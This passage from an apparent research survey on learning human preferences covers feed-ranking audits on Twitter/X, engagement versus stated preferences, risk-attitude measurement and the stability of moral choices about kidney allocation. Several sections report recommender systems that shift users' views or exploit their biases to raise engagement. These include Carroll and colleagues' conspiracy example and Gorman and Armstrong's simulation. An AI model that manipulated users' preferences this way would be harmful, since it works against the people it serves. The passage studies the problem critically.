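Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so greed doesn't explain these results. They also assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real preferences. Most people would probably agree in the chips example, but this is a normative assumption of the kind that the proof about irrational agents shows to be unavoidable.

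If one accepts the assumption, people's choices between menus can provide the missing evidence. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) shows that these choices can reveal what people wanted before they were tempted, which their choices while tempted cannot. For example, a guest who would rather sit at a table with only salad than at one with salad and chips wants to avoid the chips. The method requires people to foresee their own temptations. It would also need far too many comparisons for a feed, because the number grows slightly faster than the square of the number of items.

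### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

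The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

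Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But in the audit, people only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The chronological feed is a fairly demanding comparison, since users had chosen whom to follow. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

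Later studies found larger conflicts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. These had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did, so engagement predicted these users' choices worse than chance.

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They found that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). In an article that Stuff republished, the researchers trace this to replies. Users reply rarely, and mostly to posts that clash with their values, but the algorithm learns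 more from those few replies than from many likes. The effect was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

### Value as a hidden variable

Instead of choosing weights by hand, engineers could try to work out what each reaction implies about value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter's notifications recommending tweets in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if not, and tried to estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did.

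This requires the researchers to assume what at least one reaction means, and they call that reaction an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. A like would be a less reliable anchor because people also use likes to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

A simplified example shows how to use an anchor to interpret other reactions. Suppose users value half of all tweets, never press the button on those, and press it on 1% of tweets overall. They must then press it on 2% of the tweets they don't value. If they press it on 0.2% of the tweets they reply to, about a tenth of those tweets are unwanted (0.2/2), so a reply implies a 90% chance that the user values the tweet.

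The calculation assumes that replying does not itself change how likely someone is to press the button on an unwanted tweet. When Milli, Belli and Hardt made the same assumption about clicks, their model gave a clicked notification only a 32% chance of being valuable, down from the 50% they had started with. But people often click on a notification to find out what it is, and only then reject it. Once the model allowed for this, the figure rose to 65%, compared with 93% for replies.

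The same three days of data from millions of users made a click look like a bad sign under one assumption and a good sign under another. The researchers preferred the second model partly because its results matched what they expected of people. That is reasonable, but it means the model partly reflects its designers' expectations about users. They recommended comparing its estimates with surveys, which would be a more independent test.

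The 93% figure for replies is hard to reconcile with what Epstein and colleagues found. Replies to a notification may differ from replies in a feed, and the platform changed a great deal between the two studies. The anchor could also be unreliable, because someone who enjoys an argument in the moment has little reason to press "See less often", even if they later regret spending the evening on it.

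### Reactions to what the feed has already chosen

Omar can only react to posts that he sees. If he would love astronomy but his feed has never shown him any, his record contains no evidence of that interest. If the feed shows him only the astronomy posts that the program expects him to click on, his click rate will exaggerate his interest in the subject. Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem, because the program's guesses determine which posts he sees.

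Showing people some posts at random would help in inferring their preferences from clicks. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated how users behave when they value a tweet and when they don't by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They had to assume how often users valued each kind, and chose never for the random notifications and half the time for the algorithm's. They warned that if the algorithm had been selecting for clicks, its notifications would attract extra clicks for reasons other than value.

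Random posts are often dull, so platforms have a reason to show few of them. The 2026 version of X's code can move one post by a little-known author up to about fifteenth place in the feed, which JOPR describes as a way for such posts to get noticed. This gives the program some evidence about posts it would otherwise not show, but only one at a time.

The Twitter audit had a similar limitation. Milli and colleagues could ask each person about only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. A user might welcome polite posts from political opponents, but the twenty tweets may not have included any. The other half, taken from the chronological feed, also depended on the algorithm, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

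### Preferences that the feed changes

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views on policy and current events. By the end, 11.7% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

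Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. The researchers attribute this to users still following the accounts the algorithm led them to. This may also be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, found no political effects. The changes on X were small, and the researchers found no change in people's party identification or their hostility to the other side. But an observer who inferred a person's original interests from the accounts they follow would partly be measuring the algorithm's influence.

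*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a system that learns from engagement may change people's preferences even if nobody intends it to. In its example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three posts the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him.

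It is unclear what the system should maximise instead. If it maximises only the preferences Bob starts with, it will leave him alone, but if he starts as a believer, it will keep him one and draw him back if he ever has doubts. A system that maximises only his next reaction gains nothing by converting him, but it may fill his feed with clickbait, which gets clicks at first but eventually makes him trust it less. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no system, which in his case means the system does nothing.

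The numbers alone cannot show whether the influence is harmful. They could equally describe someone who hated opera until a friend dragged them to a performance, and who has been grateful ever since.

### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong simulated what happens when a recommender is given a user's biases but not their values. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and characters, relate to the user's preferences. Five others relate to the user's irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. If a video is a distance d from the user's preferences and b from their irrationalities, they finish it with probability exp(−d² − b²). Watching it is worth 10 − 100d² to them, where 0 is the value of doing something else.

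Suppose a user has a 47% chance of finishing a video with d² = 0.05 and b² = 0.70, and would gain 5 from it. The same user has a 77% chance of finishing another video, with d² = 0.12 and b² = 0.14, but would lose 2 from it. A system that maximises completed videos picks the second.

In the simulation, a system given both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but their utility was about −2.4. With a system that simply chose the video each user would like best, users finished only 46%, but their utility was about +3.

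A system initially given only the irrationalities was at first as successful as one given only the preferences, but much worse for users. As the two systems learned from what people watched, both moved towards the −2.4 of the system given full information, so the one that started with only the preferences became worse for users. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that teaching a system people's values directly is safer than teaching it their biases and having it infer their values from behaviour.

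The sizes of these effects depend on numbers that the researchers chose. They assumed that watching leaves the user worse off whenever d² exceeds 0.1, and with a higher threshold a merely adequate video would have counted as a gain. But the two goals conflict whenever irrationalities affect what people watch, regardless of the threshold.

### Faults in what people say

What people say they want may be no better a guide to their preferences than their clicks. Someone may say in a survey that they want in-depth reporting because they would like to be the sort of person who reads it, then enjoy an hour of cat videos without regret. Netflix originally based its recommendations on users' ratings, but according to Gorman and Armstrong it found engagement more useful for its business. This is some evidence that ratings miss things, although a business can benefit from knowing what people will watch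 whether or not they are glad they watched it.

People may also sincerely want things that are bad for public debate. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by stated preference, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranking. However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. But in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the feeds that participants put together did not cut them off from opposing views, so stated preferences do not always produce an echo chamber.

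Users react to posts all day but seldom answer surveys, and few would want to rate every post. Several researchers have therefore tried to use a small number of answers to correct or guide a large amount of behavioural data, as the "See less often" anchor does. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes the posts that the engagement algorithm has chosen for a user and reorders them according to the user's answers to a questionnaire about values. The reordered feed still reflects the interests inferred from the user's clicks, but it cannot include a post that the algorithm left out.

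The way researchers ask people what they want from a feed also affects the results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and others filled in a structured form. People preferred the interview-based feed to the baseline feed 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. With the form, 33% favoured the new feed and 28% the baseline, which is too close to count as a preference. An interview may help people express wishes that a form doesn't ask about. But participants judged the feeds by saying which they preferred, so any doubts about stated preferences apply to this result too.

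## Measuring the same people's appetite for risk in 39 ways

Studies of social media feeds usually compare one record of clicks with one set of survey answers, so when the two disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Psychologists and economists have measured the same people's attitudes to risk in dozens of ways.

Attitude to risk should be one of the easier parts of a utility function to measure. Money is easy to count, and an experimenter can state the probabilities exactly. In standard theory, a person's attitude to every monetary gamble also comes from a single feature, the curvature of their utility function for money. Suppose Rosa's utility for winning x dollars is √x. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, which is also the utility of $25, so she would swap the coin toss for any certain sum above $25, even though it pays $50 on average.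 If her utility function were a straight line, she would swap it only for a sum above $50.

The same curve determines how Rosa treats every other gamble. If she is more cautious than most people in one test, she should be more cautious than most in the next.

### A day of tests in Basel and Berlin

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, checked whether this is so. They had 1,507 healthy young adults spend a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin and complete 39 measures of three types:

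- Nine measures came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Most of the tasks involved real money, and participants could double or lose a bonus of 10 euros in Berlin or 15 francs in Basel.
- Twenty-two came from questionnaires about willingness to take risks. Some questions were general, and others were as specific as how likely the person would be to go white-water rafting at high water.
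- Eight recorded how often people did risky things, such as smoking, taking drugs or gambling.

The tasks correlated with one another at only 0.08 on average, and with self-reported willingness to take risks at 0.06. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.08 means that someone in the more daring half on one task has about a 53% chance of being in the more daring half on another. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the result was almost what random ranks would have produced. These findings weaken the case for trusting tasks more than questionnaires, as many economists do on the grounds that questionnaire answers have no consequences for the person giving them.

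Other researchers have also found that measures of risk appetite disagree. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, cite a study that used two lottery tasks and a survey question to classify people as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Any two of these measures put only about 55% of participants in the same category.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

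The tasks could give different results just because each one is a noisy measure of the same attitude. To find out how noisy they were, Frey and colleagues had 109 of the Berlin participants repeat the battery six months later. The two sets of scores on each task correlated at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.68 for self-reported willingness to take risks.

People may also have changed in those six months. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, separated change from random error by combining data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, with gaps of up to 20 years between tests. They modelled the correlation between two tests t years apart as

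correlation = rel × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ))

Here rel is the measure's reliability, c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is how stable that share is from one year to the next. When t is 0, the correlation equals rel, so reliability is the correlation we would expect if people retook the test immediately, with no memory of their first answers.

| Figure | Source | Behavioural tasks | Self-reported willingness | Reported frequency of risky acts |
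|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Correlation after six months | Frey and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Average correlation with measures of the same type | Bagaïni and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation with measures of the same type | Frey and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With three quarters of the variation in task scores being random error, averaging several tasks would cancel some of it. If k tasks measure the same thing equally well and have independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

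reliability of the average = k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel)

For rel = 0.25 and k = 12, this is 3/3.75 = 0.8, a common standard for a dependable measure. Twelve tasks would take each person a long time, since the eight in Basel and Berlin took up a morning and part of an afternoon.

The formula also assumes that the tasks measure the same thing, which the low correlations put in doubt. To check, we can estimate what the correlation between two tasks would be without random error, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.08, this gives

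0.08 / √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.32

On these figures, noise explains only part of the disagreement, since two error-free measures of one attitude would correlate at 1. However, the calculation combines a correlation from Frey and colleagues with a reliability from Bagaïni and colleagues, and the result depends heavily on that choice. It is 0.08/0.46 = 0.17 with Frey and colleagues' own retest figure, and 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 with Bagaïni and colleagues' own correlation. The second figure is higher partly because nearly all of Bagaïni and colleagues' tasks concerned money, such as investment and insurance, so one would expect them to agree more.

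The gap between tasks and self-reports is harder to attribute to noise. Bagaïni and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Correcting 0.1 in the same way gives 0.1/√(0.25 × 0.61) = 0.26. Frey and colleagues also found that the gap persisted after they corrected for error. In the meta-analysis, differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same type and covered the same area of life explained about 19%.

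Small stakes may be another reason for the disagreement, since people may not think hard about a €10 bonus. Standard theory also predicts very little caution at such stakes if utility depends on total wealth rather than on the winnings alone. Someone with €20,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would pay only about a quarter of a cent to avoid a coin toss to win or lose €10. If participants differ much in how they treat such gambles, differences in the curvature of their utility functions are unlikely to be the reason.

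Random error matters less to researchers who study groups. Zhu and colleagues point out that averaging over many people cancels it, so a noisy task can still show how a population behaves on average. This doesn't help anyone who wants to model one person, such as Rosa.

### When the method of asking reverses the answer

Some inconsistencies are too regular to be random. In three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), people chose between two bets and later priced each one separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

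Lichtenstein and Slovic also recorded an interview with a student who had done this with the following pair:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | The student's three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

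The student chose B over A all three times, but priced A higher every time. No utility function fits both sets of answers. If A is worth 550 points to him and B is worth 400, and he prefers more points to fewer, he should choose A. Someone who acted on all of these answers could pay 550 points for A, swap it for B, and sell B for 400, losing 150 points.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. The 1,600 points therefore raise the price of A. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the amount to win influences them less. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment in Las Vegas and found reversals there too, including for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

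Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should give the same answer. Results like these show that they often don't, and Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people frequently construct a preference while answering instead of looking up one they already have. A constructed preference depends on how the question is put, but it is not necessarily a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no view on the matter. The student's answers were far from arbitrary, and he told Lichtenstein that he was satisfied with them.

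Asking the student the same question more often would not have helped, because he was already consistent within each method. A modeller could fit one utility function to his prices and another to his choices, but would then need another reason to prefer one. Frey and colleagues suggest that the tasks in their study may have disagreed for a similar reason. Each task presents risk differently, and people may construct a different preference for each.

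### Mistakes that look like attitudes to risk

A second possibility is that some answers have little to do with risk. People tend to pay more than the average payoff for a small chance of a gain, and less than the average payoff for a large chance of one. With losses, they are cautious when the chance is small and gamble when it is large. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, this fourfold pattern arises because people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

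Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern would persist without risk. Participants priced sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so any other price is a mistake.

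The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly with lotteries tended to show them strongly with mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that many supposed attitudes to risk are mistakes people make because it takes effort to work out what a lottery is worth.

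Suppose Rosa prices both versions at $19. An observer who saw only her price for the lottery would infer that she gives up $3.50 to avoid risk. But she gives up the same amount with the mirror, which has no risk. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the $3.50 would belong to her planner, and the observer would be wrong to put it into her utility function.

Several economists and psychologists have disputed these results. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in a comment also titled *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. According to a post on the research blog Data Colada, 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent prices,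 such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance.

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. The correct price for a mirror with ten $25 boxes is $2.50. If four fifths of participants gave that price and the rest picked numbers at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50, the mean would be 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. Participants would appear to overvalue small chances and, for the same reason, undervalue large ones.

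Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the mean prices for mirrors still deviate in the direction of the fourfold pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains strong. Oprea also points out that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made far fewer errors as they went along. But a minority of careless participants could shift the mean even in this group. They could also create the correlation, because someone who answers carelessly about mirrors probably does so about lotteries too.

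New experiments are more informative than further analysis of the same data. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several, with more than 4,000 participants. They tested caution about small gambles and the common ratio effect, a relative of Allais's paradox in which people switch to the riskier option when the chances of winning both prizes shrink in the same proportion. Some versions stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and a separate analysis covered only tasks that people had understood. Either way, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the riskless ones. Oprea did not study exactly the same patterns, but the results suggest that confusion about the riskless tasks contributed a good deal to the similarity he found between the two kinds of task.

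But people who understand a task can still choose badly. Bernheim and colleagues found that checks for misunderstanding missed a substantial fraction of the objectively bad choices in the riskless tasks, and may miss even more in risky ones. They also asked people how confident they were in their choices, but low confidence was a poor sign of a mistake, because people often reported it when they merely doubted that a gamble would pay off or found the options about equally good.

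Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the fourfold pattern even when no risk is involved, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, and called its consequences "normatively unacceptable". On this view, complexity helps to explain the pattern, and an adviser should correct for it when working out what someone really wants.

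Whoever is right about prospect theory, the dispute is a problem for inferring one person's utility function from the prices they offer for lotteries. Rosa could offer $19 because she is confused, careless or averse to risk, and an adviser should respond differently in each case.

### A stable trait in self-reports

Frey and colleagues nevertheless found evidence of a lasting attitude to risk. Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of three parts: a general factor R that can affect every measure, a specific factor shared by a few related measures, such as those about health or investment, and a remainder. Together, the factors explained 31% of the variation in scores. R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of all the variation.

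R was much more stable than most of the individual measures. Its scores correlated at 0.85 over six months, so someone in the more daring half at the start had roughly an 82% chance of being in that half six months later. Frey and colleagues compare R to the general factor in intelligence tests, although similar models explain about 50% of the variation in those tests.

R came almost entirely from self-reports. It accounted for little or none of the variation in the tasks, and none of the 13 measures kept for fitting the model best, out of 39, was a task. R also covered reports of real activities, such as smoking. But the same bias could affect people's reports of what they do and what they are like. Someone who thinks of themselves as daring may exaggerate both, and would probably do so again six months later.

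Frey and colleagues doubt that bias explains everything, and cite research on the related trait of impulsivity. In that research, reports from people who knew the participant correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks did.

Memory may give self-reports their advantage. A person asked about taking risks in general can draw on years of experience, while a task records a few minutes of behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. The person's answer is in effect an average over that experience, and getting a similar average from tasks would take a dozen of them.

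However, R is a score for ranking people from cautious to daring, not a measure of the curvature of their utility functions. Risky acts also have causes other than a taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues mention opportunity (people with cars have more chances to drive dangerously) and addiction. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, would report a risky habit whether he valued smoking or was addicted to it.

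Financial companies already use questionnaires of this kind, partly because the law requires them to assess clients' attitudes to risk. The answers can help an adviser judge whether Rosa is more cautious than other clients, but the adviser can't work out from them that she would accept $25 in place of a coin toss for $100. A lottery task could produce such a figure, but a different task might well produce a different one.

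## Asking the same moral question again: choices between kidney patients

Tasks that measure attitudes to risk have low reliability, which researchers usually estimate by retesting people once, months or years later. A group based mainly at Duke University instead asked the same people identical moral questions up to twenty times within two weeks. In each question, two patients need a kidney, only one kidney is available, and the participant chooses who should get it.

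Comparisons like these already inform policy. In early 2022 OPTN, the network that designs American rules for allocating organs, asked 431 people from the transplant community to compare pairs of patient profiles (OPTN, 2022). It combined their answers into weights for its kidney committee to discuss.

### Turning choices into weights

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies. In the larger one, they described each patient by five features, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. They assumed that each participant gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a priority score for each patient. The Bradley–Terry model, with priority scores in place of utilities, then gives the chance that the participant chooses patient A over patient B.

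Suppose two patients differ only in that A has one more dependent, and a participant called Hana chooses A 73% of the time. As with tea and coffee, this implies a gap of about 1, so a dependent has a weight of about 1. If she is equally likely to choose a patient with two more dependents or one who would gain five more years of life, the five years are worth about 2 to her, so each year has a weight of about 0.4. In the studies, patients usually differed in several ways at once, so the researchers used logistic regression, which finds the weights that make all of a person's answers together most probable.

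The table applies a full set of weights for Hana to one of the study's scenarios.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Hana's weight | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 0.4 | +2.0 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Obesity level | Normal | Overweight | 0 | 0 |

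A leads by 1.8, so Hana chooses A 86% of the time. In another scenario, A would gain ten more years than B, has one more dependent and has waited just as long. A's lead is then 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and Hana chooses A 99% of the time. Hana is imaginary, but the real participants were about as consistent. They gave their usual answer to these two questions 85.8% and 99.6% of the time.

### Up to ten sessions in two weeks

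Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and asked them to answer 60 questions in each of ten sessions. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left, to make repeated questions harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of people who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

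Response instability is how often a person departs from their own most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. It was 1% or less on scenarios where nearly everyone agreed. Boerstler and colleagues report an average of around 10–18% on controversial scenarios, with a range of 12% to 14% across the three in the second study. Some people never changed their answer to a controversial question, while others chose each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study never changed their answer on any of the six scenarios.

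Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, for example averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one scenario. Slips of the mouse are also an unlikely cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients was not decisive either. In one uncontroversial scenario, the patients differed on all five features, yet people gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

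The best predictor of consistency was how close the decision was. On the controversial scenarios, participants were more consistent when the gap between their priority scores for the two patients was larger (a correlation of 0.43). The researchers first rescaled each participant's weights to the same overall size. Without this, the result would have been partly circular, because logistic regression gives small weights to people who answer erratically, which makes all their decisions look close.

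### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 1,410 people, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The researchers described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney.

Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six repeated scenarios. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly divided. People whose choices depended on many features were less consistent than those who relied on a few.

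The researchers also wanted to know whether people were changing the way they decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. The measure of model stability is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

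If two models each pick patient A half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Identical models score 1, and models that agree only as often as expected by chance score 0. Model instability is 1 minus model stability.

A low score does not prove that a person's values have changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by simulating people who followed a fixed rule. In their second study, models from different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants. They took the difference as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated people made no random errors, so such errors by real participants could explain some or all of the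 difference.

They also found that models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person in different sessions. This gap understates how much more similar a person's choices are to their own in other sessions than to someone else's. The researchers built the models for comparing different people from all of each person's sessions, so those models contained less error than ones built from a single session.

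The effect of time is better evidence that a person's weights really change. If Hana's weights stayed fixed and her departures from them were independent of one another, her answers in sessions eight days apart would agree as well as those in sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the rank correlation was only −0.12.

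Less stable participants were also harder to predict. When the researchers split participants at the median on each measure of stability, 153 fell in the less stable half on both and 147 in the more stable half on both. For each person, they trained small neural networks on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. One type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

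Some of this gap is unavoidable, since erratic answers are hard to predict by definition. But in three of the four comparisons, errors for the least stable group also grew with the number of questions since training. Purely random variation in their answers would not have that effect.

### What 15% instability costs

Suppose Hana gives her usual answer to a close question 85% of the time and, at random, the opposite answer the other 15%. If a researcher asks her twice, her answers conflict when exactly one of them is her usual answer, which happens about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255). A model does best by always predicting her usual answer, so it cannot be right more than 85% of the time, however much data it has. It could beat that limit only if the opposite answers were not really random, for instance if she gave them when tired and the model had data on how tired she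 was.

An average of 15% could also arise if 70% of participants never changed their answer and the other 30% tossed a coin each time. The limit on prediction would still be 85%, but only half of the coin-tossers' pairs of answers would conflict, which is 15% of all pairs. The coin-tossers would have no usual answer to discover, and their answers would be non-attitudes.

The real participants seem to fall between these extremes. In the scenario from the table, the standard deviation of people's consistency was 14 percentage points. If everyone had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 8 to 11 points, with each person answering ten to twenty times.

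Repeating questions helps if people depart from their usual answers at random. Asking Hana a question three times and taking the majority answer, instead of asking once, lowers the chance of recording the wrong answer as her usual one from 15% to 6%. But a session of 60 questions took about 22 minutes in the larger study, so asking every question three times would take over an hour.

A researcher with little time would prefer to ask only the most informative questions, an approach called active learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these tend to be close decisions, since the researcher learns little from a question whose answer is 99% certain. But people answer close questions least consistently. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, found in simulations that active learning can still work if instability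 is fairly small and the model roughly matches how the person decides.

### Reasons that choices do not show

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public as they made three such choices, to find out how people decide. In one pair, taken from the earlier study, patient A would gain 10 years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three.

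Two participants who chose A gave different reasons. One thought ten more years would let A see a child grow into a young adult. The other felt that the patients' advantages cancelled out, and chose whoever had waited longer. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell that, if A had no dependents, the first participant would lose their main reason for choosing A, while the second might not change their answer.

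Many participants also used rules that fixed weights cannot represent. One cared whether a patient had dependents, but not whether the patient had one or two. For this person, a model with a single weight per dependent would underestimate the difference between none and one and overestimate the difference between one and two. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought survival on dialysis became doubtful.

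*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) offers a partial solution by fitting Boerstler and colleagues' data with models that allow for thresholds and for features that matter less as they increase. These models were highly accurate and gave more insight into how people decide than standard models. But researchers still have to infer the rules from choices, and two different rules can produce the same choices over any limited set of patients.

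A forced choice also hides whether the person has a preference at all. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) uses a similar kidney task to study indecision directly, whereas earlier research had concentrated on strict preferences. In the interviews, 6 of the 20 participants were unsure of some of their judgements, and several wanted more information about the patients. Someone who imagines a patient's dependents as toddlers one day and teenagers another may give different answers even if their values haven't changed.

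### Noise or a change of mind

While explaining themselves, four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks more like moral learning than error. If a participant in one of the larger experiments had made the same discovery between sessions, the researchers would have recorded only a changed answer.

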